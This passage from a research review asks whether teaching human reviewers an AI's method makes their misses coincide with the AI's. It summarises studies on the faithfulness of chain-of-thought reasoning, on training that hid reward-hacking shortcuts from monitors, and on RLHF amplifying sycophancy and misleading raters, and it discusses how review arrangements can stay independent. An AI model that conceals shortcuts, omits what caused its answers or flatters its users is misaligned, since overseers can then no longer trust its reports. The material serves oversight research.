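| Spread | 225 | 30.25 |
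| Squared error of the average | 25 | 210.25 |

The reviewer's error has fallen from €10 million to €9 million, but the average of the two estimates is now €14.5 million too high, up from €5 million. The training would make the final estimate slightly more accurate for an organisation that relied on the reviewer alone, but much less accurate for one that averaged the two estimates.

More spread doesn't always make the average more accurate. If the reviewer had said €60 million, the spread would have been 900, but the average would have been €90 million, twice as far from the truth as €105 million. Romaniega likewise argues that ability and diversity don't have equal roles in the formula, and that Page made a basic mathematical error in using it to argue for diversity.

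### How many judges a group is worth

A similar calculation shows how much a large group loses when its members make similar errors. Suppose there are n judges whose errors average zero and have the same variance, σ², and that the correlation between two judges' errors averages r. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when:

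**m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

If r is 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 4.8. The limit is 1/r, or 5, however many judges are added.

Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, tried to lower that correlation by having people think in different ways. They told some participants to follow their intuition and gave them only a few seconds per question, and told others to think carefully about their reasons and gave them unlimited time. A control group also had unlimited time but got no instructions about how to think.

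In the first study, 152 people estimated the dates of 40 historical events. In the second, 98 people estimated the chances of a win, draw or loss in 48 World Cup football matches, and Keck and Tang compared their answers with betting odds. The table shows results for groups of ten, with the last line of each study giving the formula's estimate of what the group is worth:

| | Analytical | Intuitive | Control | Five analytical, five intuitive |
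|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates: average error | 101 years | 99 years | 94 years | 77 years |
| Dates: correlation | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Dates: independent judges | 3.8 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Football: average error | 16.2 points | 14.7 points | 15.9 points | 11.1 points |
| Football: correlation | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Football: independent judges | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The correlations for the mixed groups are averages over all 45 pairs of people. For pairs with one analytical and one intuitive judge, the correlation was −0.03 for dates and 0.41 for football. The numbers of independent judges are rough estimates because people's errors didn't average zero, but ten people who thought about football in the same way were still equivalent to barely more than one independent judge.

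A third study, with 3,695 people, bears most directly on the choice between skill and independence. Participants guessed people's weight from photographs, and those who relied on intuition were off by an average of 39 pounds, compared with 32 for analytical judges. Groups of 30 analytical judges were off by 27.2 pounds and groups of 30 intuitive judges by 33.5, but groups with 15 of each were off by only 19.8, more than a quarter less than the analytical groups.

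Keck and Tang warn that this may not work in tasks such as formal logic, where intuition can be much less accurate. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012), a simulation study, similarly describes earlier research in which diversity tended to matter more for estimating quantities and ability for hard technical or mathematical problems. Code review is closer to the technical problems. Two mistaken approvals of unsafe code also don't cancel each other, as a high estimate and a low one can.

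### When nobody knows how accurate the AI is

Reviewers often have to decide how much weight to give an AI without knowing how accurate it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure that using an AI's prediction will improve on their own judgment. They assume the person knows how the AI's predictions relate to their own but is unsure how accurate the AI's predictions are.

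If the two parties' errors are negatively correlated and the AI's predictions have at least some minimum relation to the truth, a cautious rule guarantees an improvement. The person works out what the AI would be expected to predict given their own estimate, then moves a little in the direction in which the AI's actual prediction differs. If the errors may be positively correlated, such a rule exists only when:

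**γ < δ × noise share**

Here γ is the largest covariance the person thinks possible between their own errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth. The noise share is the fraction of the variation in the person's judgments that comes from error. If δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.3 for a person with a noise share of 60%, and below 0.1 for a more skilled person with a noise share of 20%.

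Training reviewers in the AI's method could make this condition harder to meet, both by lowering the noise share and by raising γ. A trained reviewer might then judge better alone but gain less from combining their judgment with the AI's. The condition concerns only what the reviewer can guarantee in advance. A reviewer who knew exactly how accurate the AI was could benefit from any useful information it added.

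Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human and AI errors using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, though some of that correlation may come from events that surprised everyone. For predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.22. The correlation is also positive in most other direct measurements of human and AI errors.

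The researchers then tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by telling it to correct for likely human errors, argue against the obvious view, or use different information. Only one of twelve combinations of instructions and task made the correlation negative. On the forecasting questions, telling the AI to correct for human errors brought the correlation even closer to 1, at 0.995.

The one success came from contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, which changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. It made the model less accurate, raising its mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined human and AI prediction fell slightly, from 0.00510 to 0.00490. Less accurate intuitive judges similarly improved the groups that guessed people's weight.

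### Seeing how a model works

None of those studies taught people how a model reaches its answers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) came closer, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some could see its formula, and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups on nearly all the flats. The simplest formula was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, with a fixed adjustment.

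In the first experiment, people who saw this simple formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely on ordinary flats, where they would have done better to accept them. The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who had seen a formula corrected this mistake less than people who hadn't. A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result.

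These experiments also show why a model's help can be worthwhile despite such errors. People with a model were more accurate than people without one on ordinary flats, but less accurate on a one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms. Whether the model was worth using would depend on how many flats were unusual and how much harm a large mistake would do.

The formula seems to have caused trouble mainly by distracting people from how unusual a flat was, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. In the third experiment, people priced every flat before they heard about the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected its large mistakes about as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and again there was no significant difference between the two groups.

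In a pilot for the third experiment, people came closer to adopting the model's method. After they saw the simple formula on earlier flats, their first estimates of new flats were closer to the model's predictions, which they hadn't yet seen. The researchers suspect that people had learned the dollar values and started using them. This could make someone better at pricing ordinary flats but would also lead them to overvalue a third bathroom.

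All the participants were laypeople using one simple model for a short time, so the experiments can't show whether a professional who had studied the model's weaknesses would make the same mistakes.

### One reviewer or several

The best choice can change when a second person reviews the same work. Suppose half of an AI's errors are slips in following its procedure, and half come from the procedure itself. An untrained reviewer misses 48% of both kinds. A trained reviewer misses only 10% of the slips but 70% of the errors caused by the procedure. Either reviewer can stop the work, and within each kind of error their misses are unrelated:

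| Reviewers | Slips missed | Procedure errors missed | All errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| One trained | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Two untrained | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Two trained | 1% | 49% | 25% |
| One of each | 5% | 34% | 19% |

If the trained reviewer misses 25% of planted errors, their ratio is 1.6, below the break-even point, so training helps a reviewer who works alone. But two trained reviewers let through more errors than two untrained ones, and a pair with one trained and one untrained reviewer lets through the fewest. A manager who judged the training by individual results would train everyone and end up with a weaker pair.

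The mixed pair catches more errors than two trained reviewers only if the untrained reviewer is reasonably competent. If the untrained reviewer missed 95% of both kinds of error, the mixed pair would let through 38% of errors, compared with 25% for two trained reviewers. Skill therefore matters most when people without training can hardly judge the work, as in the SmartVault.

The mix of errors matters just as much. If nine-tenths of the AI's errors were slips, two trained reviewers would miss 5.8% of all errors, while one trained and one untrained reviewer would miss 7.7%. But developers may well remove most slips before anyone reviews the AI's work, as acceptance testing did in the reactor software that Bishop described. If the remaining errors come mostly from the AI's procedure, a reviewer who judges differently becomes more valuable, even if they catch fewer errors overall.

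## Is the reasoning taught to overseers the reasoning the AI uses?

Somebody has to find out how an AI judges code before they can teach its method to reviewers. The easiest source is the AI's own account, and all three views about teaching depend on that account being roughly true.

### Computation, written reasoning and explanation

A language model produces an answer by passing numbers through a very large network, and nobody can simply read that computation. Many models also write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input as it continues writing. If a reviewer later asks the model why it approved a file, the explanation it gives then cannot have affected the approval.

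*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when everything that matters in the prompt affects the answer through the written steps. Reasoning is unfaithful when some of that information bypasses the steps, which may look plausible even if they had no effect on the answer. One test of faithfulness is whether changing the written steps changes the answer. Another is whether the steps include everything in the prompt that influenced the answer.

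Suppose the AI approves a code file that it would have rejected without a comment saying a senior engineer had approved it. The AI's written reasoning mentions only the cleaning function. Every step in that reasoning may be true, and a reviewer could check them all without learning that the comment changed the AI's decision.

### How often written reasoning leaves out the cause

Researchers usually use planted hints to test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions using the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's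 did so 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports those figures and extends the test to 12 models that anyone can download. Hints changed their answers 10,276 times. Young used two methods to check whether the models admitted the hint's influence. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases, and a panel of three models judged the cases where it found none.

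| Hint | Admitted, according to Claude | Admitted, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

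The gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because the phrase search counts any mention of the professor, even when the model attributes its answer to something else.

Rates for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, as judged by Claude, and size explained little of the difference. The rates also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, partly because Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, got 59% for the same model and only 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. An organisation therefore cannot rely on any single figure to decide how far to trust its own AI's account, especially as newer models have replaced most of those tested.

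A course based on a model's final answers would probably leave out more than one based on its full reasoning. By a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. Some of this gap may just reflect short answers, since the models only had to choose an option.

Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found them on ordinary test questions. For example, a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations experimentally and found cases where the written reasoning left out important parts of a decision. Tools for examining a model's internal workings didn't improve the results on the small reasoning model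 it tested, which is discouraging for proposals to check an AI's account against its internals.

### Steps that look important

Even a complete account may not show which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small Qwen models solve mathematics problems. They then restarted each model 50 times from every point in its written reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. They could then measure the importance of each step:

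**importance = chance of that answer after the step − chance before it**

In one solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This had no effect. Later it wrote, in much the same style, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance that it would reach its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The better models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of the best possible score. A model trained for the task came close to that score when the final answer was wrong, but not when it was right. This is a problem for teaching, because most examples of a good AI's reasoning end in right answers. The experiment didn't test people, who might do better or worse.

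An AI's written reasoning sometimes has little effect on its answer. When the smallest model was allowed to reason at length, it was already likely to reach the right answer from the first step in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% when it was not. But on the hardest problems, nearly every response contained at least one step that changed the outcome. Reviewers can probably learn more from an AI's reasoning on cases it finds difficult than on the routine cases they mostly review.

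### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task properly) accidentally reached a model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the words associated with them, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before,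 so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that it had largely stopped taking shortcuts.

Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but developers can do so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed written reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood guesses that such accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It puts more weight on training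 of the final answers, the effects of which may carry over to the reasoning.

A penalty that isn't aimed at shortcuts can also make a model's written reasoning misleading. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. The models still learned shortcuts, but their written reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem.

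### What reviewers would learn from a tidy account

If the AI's stated procedure is tidier than the one it uses, a course based on the stated procedure teaches reviewers the AI's justifications and leaves out the places where its real reasoning fails. In the engineer's comment example, trained reviewers would become experts on cleaning functions and have no reason to look at comments.

Suppose trained reviewers miss 20% of the errors that come from the stated procedure, whose weak points they have studied. They miss 60% of the errors that come from cues the AI never mentions, because they have learned to look elsewhere. An untrained reviewer misses 45% of both:

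| Errors from unmentioned cues | Missed by trained reviewer | Missed by untrained reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 in 100 | 32 | 45 |
| 62.5 in 100 | 45 | 45 |
| 70 in 100 | 48 | 45 |

These figures are invented, but they show that a partly false account can still be worth teaching.

People who adopt a procedure that the AI doesn't really follow will make that procedure's mistakes, which may not coincide with the AI's. This partly eases the concern of those who oppose teaching. But reviewers may trust an answer more when it comes with a justification they recognise, as people did when a recommendation to reject an idea came with rationales. The third view loses some of its advantage, since a reviewer who picks a second method to cover the stated procedure's weaknesses may leave the weaknesses of the AI's actual reasoning uncovered.

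Justifications can mislead even when they sound sincere and detailed. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source. On one set of sources, a Claude model argued in 65.1% of its written reasoning that the source was misinformation, then departed from it. In its reasoning, GPT-4o most commonly failed by discussing the document's structure and never mentioning that it had departed from the source. A reviewer who read the Claude model's reasoning without the original instruction would see a responsible judgment, and might learn to make the same one.

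Teaching overseers about the AI's failures is least affected by any mismatch between the reasoning taught and the reasoning the AI uses. A list of the AI's errors comes from checking its answers, so it doesn't depend on the AI's account of itself. But the list can include only the errors that somebody caught.

Written reasoning can also be useful when it is incomplete. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that it can remain highly informative for monitoring even when it is unfaithful. A reviewer who reads that the AI relied on a stolen answer key has learned something important. But it would be a mistake to treat the absence of such an admission as evidence that nothing was wrong.

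### Training on human approval

Like the model trained on a panel's decisions about new ideas, an AI can pick up errors that its reviewers tend to accept, even if nobody has taught the reviewers how it works. Developers often train language models on human approval. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the AI to score highly. This raises the informed oversight problem again. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an answer with invented references will do as well as one with real references unless somebody looks them up.

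A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose an AI makes two kinds of error equally often, and reviewers miss 10% of one kind and 50% of the other, for an average of 30%. Suppose also that training keeps each kind of error in proportion to how often people approved it. Out of 100 errors, 5 of the first kind and 25 of the second survive. The same reviewers would now miss 43% of the AI's errors. In general:

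**new miss rate = old miss rate + variance of the miss rate across errors / old miss rate**

Here the variance is 0.04, so the rate rises by 0.04 / 0.30, or about 13 percentage points. If planted errors are still split evenly between the two kinds, the coincident-failure ratio rises from 1 to about 1.4, even though the reviewers haven't changed. The AI makes fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them are ones its reviewers tend to accept.

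Real training is messier than this kind of filtering. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. For light training of strength β:

**change in how common a flaw is ≈ β × covariance of the flaw and the reward**

A flaw therefore becomes more common if answers with it tend to score higher than answers without it, and rarer if they tend to score lower. The researchers tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others.

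Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that some raters share the user's misconception, which would make the AI's errors coincide with the raters' own. OpenAI faced the general problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

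Selection has the strongest effect on hard problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) examined mathematical answers that an imperfect automatic checker had accepted. Human reviewers found that 28% of the accepted answers were wrong on problems that took few attempts, compared with 49% on those that took the most. If a checker accepts all right answers and 10% of wrong ones, 9% of accepted answers are wrong when the AI is right half the time, but 66% are wrong when it is right one time in twenty. The share would rise in the same way for a human reviewer who was equally lenient on easy and hard problems.

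Direct evidence that approval training makes people worse at reviewing is weaker than it once seemed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that in one setting, people accepted 70.2% of a model's wrong answers after such training, up from 46.7%. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) found serious faults in the set-up. The model had to answer questions about stories. The training software cut these so short that about 87% of the examples didn't contain the answer, and the reward model never saw the stories. When the critics fixed these faults and made other changes, including using a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with people. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to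 mislead.

If approval training does work like a filter, it acts as a first review and the person who later checks the AI provides the second, so the earlier figures for pairs of reviewers apply. If both raters and reviewers were trained, 25% of the original errors would get through both stages, compared with 23% if neither group was trained and 19% if only one was. A course that improves every individual reviewer could therefore let more errors through if it also trained the people whose approval shaped the AI.

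## Ways of arranging review that keep judgments independent, and how to measure them

An organisation can protect its reviewers' independence by controlling what they see, when they see it, and which of them learn the AI's procedure. Hiding the AI's verdict does little to make a reviewer independent if they already judge the way the AI does, so organisations may need several arrangements at once.

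### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The easiest arrangement is to have reviewers record a verdict before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a substitute. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

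When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time. That fell to 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately and to 27% for people using the three slower designs, so the slower designs prevented a little under half of the drop. Accuracy across all meals was almost the same with either kind of design, at 56% and 57%. The three slower designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so deciding first may work no better than a half-minute wait.

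People found the slower designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that let its reviewers choose the software they liked best might therefore end up with the one that protects them least from the AI's mistakes.

Professionals may respond differently. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The radiologists who answered first agreed with 65% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71% for the others. Both groups took about 190 seconds per X-ray on average.

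The eight radiologists then hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about one in twenty of those that differed from the AI's. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, at 94% compared with 96%. The AI was right far more often than wrong, so answering first brought no overall gain in accuracy. With so few participants, these differences are uncertain.

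Laypeople in an experiment on criminal cases revised much more. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people read witness statements and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Each person judged three cases, and a supposed AI gave the wrong answer in the last one. Everyone gave one verdict without the AI's assessment on the screen and another with it there, but in a different order:

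| Share who were right when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict without the AI on the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Verdict with the AI on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first started out far more accurate, but many abandoned the right answer once they saw the AI's. When both groups could see the AI's answer, their verdicts didn't differ significantly. Still, few people accepted the AI's wrong assessment. Of the 74 people who judged first, 32 ended up right, 10 agreed with the AI, and the other 32 must have chosen "medium". In a review system where doubt is enough to stop the work, those last 32 might still have prevented the error.

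Judging first also had a drawback when the AI was right. In the two cases where it was, only 35.1% of people who hadn't yet seen its assessment judged both correctly, compared with 63.2% of those who had.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) provides evidence against the usual expectation that reviewers stay more independent if they judge a case before seeing an AI's answer. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 cases of rare hormonal diseases, saw an AI's diagnoses, and then diagnosed the cases again. Three others saw the AI's output alongside each case from the start. The correlation between the AI's final results and the doctors' was 0.72 to 0.88 for those who diagnosed first and 0.29 to 0.60 for the other three. Both groups reached similar accuracy. The groups were small and made up of different doctors, which may explain the difference.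 But the AI was right on 57% of the cases and junior specialists working alone on 35%, so the doctors who revised their diagnoses had good reason to move towards the AI's.

An organisation can get around this by giving weight to the first verdict even if the reviewer later withdraws it. If a reviewer rejects a piece of code and then changes their mind after reading the AI's reasons, a second person should look at the code before anyone approves it. This keeps the benefit of the early judgment while still letting reviewers learn from the AI. It also creates more work, since many of the withdrawn objections will have been mistaken.

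The AI can lose its independence too. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 70 doctors that compared an AI that gave its opinion first with one that gave it second. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% without it. The two orders didn't differ significantly overall, but doctors scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps when the AI went first.

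When the AI went second, it received the doctor's answers before giving an analysis that was supposed to be independent. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matched cases where the AI went first. A review system should therefore record both the AI's answer and the reviewer's before showing either of them the other's.

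None of these experiments measured a coincident-failure ratio, because none included errors planted independently of the AI. They give good evidence that an early verdict contains information that a later one can lose, but they don't show that judging first protects someone who has already learned to judge as the AI does.

### Hiding one reviewer's verdict from another

When two people review the same work, the second can be influenced by the first as well as by the AI. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's X-rays, and other readers settle any disagreement about whether to recall her for more tests. Only some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second, which allows an unusually large comparison of the two arrangements.

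Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed records for 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0% if they could. Seeing the first reader's decision therefore seems to have removed about one disagreement in seven. The women affected would usually have gone on to further tests without a third opinion.

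A first reader's decision not to recall had no such effect. Among women attending their first screening whom the first reader had not recalled, the second reader recalled 2.33% when the first reader's decision was hidden and 2.32% when it was visible. In AI review, the main danger is a wrongful approval, and hiding approvals might achieve less than hiding objections, at least where nearly every case is sound and a reviewer already expects the first verdict to be "no problem".

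Hiding the first reader's decision did not clearly change how many cancers the programme found (0.88% of women, compared with 0.86%). Slightly fewer women had further tests, but some of that difference probably came from the centres themselves, because they chose their own arrangements and even first readers recalled fewer women at centres that hid decisions. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of a programme without a third opinion, where hiding the first decision raised the share of cancers caught from 76% to 83% but also increased the number of unnecessary biopsies.

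A second opinion can add false alarms even when it works well. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a first reader recalled 2,928 of 99,013 cases, 616 of which were cancer. A second reader who couldn't see those decisions recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. The second reading therefore caught about 13% more cancers and added 530 false alarms.

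Secrecy can't help with an error that both reviewers would make alone, such as one they learned on the same course.

### Keeping some reviewers untaught

Teaching only some reviewers to follow the AI's procedure, and never teaching the others, deals with that problem more directly. In the earlier made-up example, a pair with one trained and one untrained reviewer let through fewer errors than two trained or two untrained reviewers.

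No trial described here has tested this split with reviewers who took a course. The closest evidence comes from comparing people's judgments with and without an AI's help. In a study by Shi and colleagues, committees judging detailed, unsafe plans for household robots were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers from one AI, and 84.9% with another AI's breakdown of the task. Help improved their judgments of safe plans, so an organisation that used only assisted reviewers would have raised fewer false alarms but approved more unsafe plans. These comparisons have the weaknesses described earlier, and they involved help with individual cases rather than training.

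Reviewers who skip the training may still learn the AI's procedure if they read its verdicts every day. Vicente and Matute's participants learned an AI's rule just by seeing its labels. Untaught reviewers should work from the original case, with the AI's verdict and reasons hidden. They should also discuss individual findings with trained colleagues only after recording their own.

Having both a trained and an untaught reviewer check each piece of work roughly doubles the labor. If either reviewer can stop the work, the pair will also hold up more sound work than either would alone. For example, if the trained reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound work and the untaught one wrongly rejects 8%, together they will hold up about 12.6% of it, assuming their false alarms are independent. The arrangement fails where untaught people can barely judge the work.

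### Giving reviewers different methods

An organisation can teach each reviewer something different instead of leaving some untaught. Software engineers have tried this for decades with perspective-based reading, in which each member of a team reads the same document as if they had a different job. Given a list of requirements, one person might draft test cases as a tester, another might sketch a design as a developer, and a third might work through it as a user. The method's inventors hoped that three people reading this way would find more faults than three reading in their usual way.

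Basili, Lanubile and colleagues (1996), in *The empirical investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tested the technique with professional developers at NASA, who read both general documents and documents from their own field. Teams that used it covered significantly more of the faults. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists several later experiments with similar results. In one, Miller and colleagues found that 50 trained students did better with assigned perspectives than with a checklist. Maldonado and colleagues and, separately, He and Carver repeated the NASA experiment and supported its main finding.

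Other attempts have failed. In one comparison, people working alone found about the same share of faults with an assigned perspective (69%) as with a checklist (70%), but three-person teams formed by pooling their results found more with the checklist. The readers with different perspectives must therefore have missed more of the same faults, although the technique is meant to reduce that overlap. In another experiment, a mixture of perspectives didn't seem to cover more faults than a single one.

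These results suggest that giving people different job titles doesn't reliably give them different difficulty functions. A "tester" and a "user" may both imagine an ordinary customer filling in a form and not think of an attacker. The railway-signalling students described earlier had more clearly different tasks, reading code or running it, but even they complemented each other on only one of two programs.

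Before committing to a set of review methods, an organisation can give reviewers using each method the same work with planted errors in it and see whether the errors they miss differ by method. The work should also include errors the AI has made, because two methods may both overlook the kinds of errors the AI makes, even if they differ on others.

### Tests, analysers and proofs

Some checks don't depend on anyone's judgment about a particular piece of code, so an AI's explanation of that code can't influence their results. A test runs the program and compares the result with the right answer. An analyser uses fixed rules to search the code for certain kinds of fault, and a proof shows mathematically that the code always meets a stated requirement.

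In the code-review example, suppose text typed into a web page must never reach the database as a command. A proof of this would have to cover every possible input, so an attempt to prove it for the code that the trained reviewer wrongly approved would fail.

The weakness of these methods is that people decide what they check. If the requirement covers text typed into a page but not text in uploaded files, the proof can be correct and an attacker can still get in. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof that it matches its specification. The proof does not depend on its programmers' intuition, but it does depend on that specification and on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler, the program that translates code for the machine.

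Automatic tools also miss some faults. A program that feeds software random inputs can find one that makes it crash, but may miss one that makes it leak private data without crashing. Tests are only as independent as the person or model that wrote them. If an AI misunderstands a requirement and writes both the code and the tests, the tests will probably expect the same wrong answer that the code gives. Many of the coding agents that repeated the radar experiment calculated the wrong circle, and tests written by those agents could easily have confirmed the mistake.

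For this reason, Ghanem argues that the people the system is for should keep authority over the specification. Where a tool can reliably check the code, a human reviewer may contribute more by asking what the requirement has left out. The reviewer also needs to be independent of the AI, since an AI that drafts a specification may omit the same cases it later overlooks in the code.

### Measuring what training does to reviewers

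An organisation that adopts any of these arrangements still needs cases with known errors to find out whether its reviewers are independent. DARPA, the American defence research agency, did something similar in a 2025 competition for automatic security systems. According to Ghanem, the finalists found 54 of the 63 weaknesses planted in the software, along with 18 real ones that nobody had known about. The organisers could calculate a miss rate for the planted weaknesses but not for the real ones, because nobody knew how many real ones there were.

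A test set for measuring reviewers' independence should include both errors the AI has made and planted ones. It should also include sound work, so that nobody can score well by rejecting everything. The planted errors shouldn't come from the AI under review or a similar model. Mistakes people made in older code are a better source.

Next, the organisers match the two kinds of error for difficulty. They can show both kinds to a panel of untaught reviewers who will take no further part, then pair each AI error with a planted one of the same general type that the panel missed about as often. This makes the ratio close to 1 for untaught people by design, so the organisers can use the set to measure what training changes, but not how independent people were to begin with.

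The organisers then divide the reviewers at random. One group takes the course, and the other spends the same time on something unrelated to the AI. Both groups judge one half of the set before the course and the other half afterwards, with the order of the halves varied between people so that a harder half can't distort the result. Here is how the results might look, with invented figures:

| Group | Kind of error | Missed before | Missed after |
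|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | The AI's | 40% | 40% |
| Trained | Planted | 40% | 25% |
| Untrained | The AI's | 40% | 36% |
| Untrained | Planted | 40% | 36% |

Trained reviewers caught the AI's errors about as well after the course as before, while the untrained group improved by four points through practice, so the course apparently cancelled that gain. A manager who looked only at the trained group's results on the AI's errors would miss this and conclude that the course had no effect. The trained reviewers also became much better at finding other errors, and their ratio rose from 1 to 1.6, while the untrained group's stayed at 1.

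Ghanem recommends reporting results separately for each kind of fault, because a reviewer can be independent of the AI on memory errors but not on access rights. Organisers should also repeat the measurement when the AI changes, and keep the test cases secret so that nobody can prepare for them.

### How many errors a trial needs

Suppose untrained reviewers miss 40% of the AI's errors and the organisers want to detect a rise to 60% among trained ones. The usual formula for comparing two rates is:

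**n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²**

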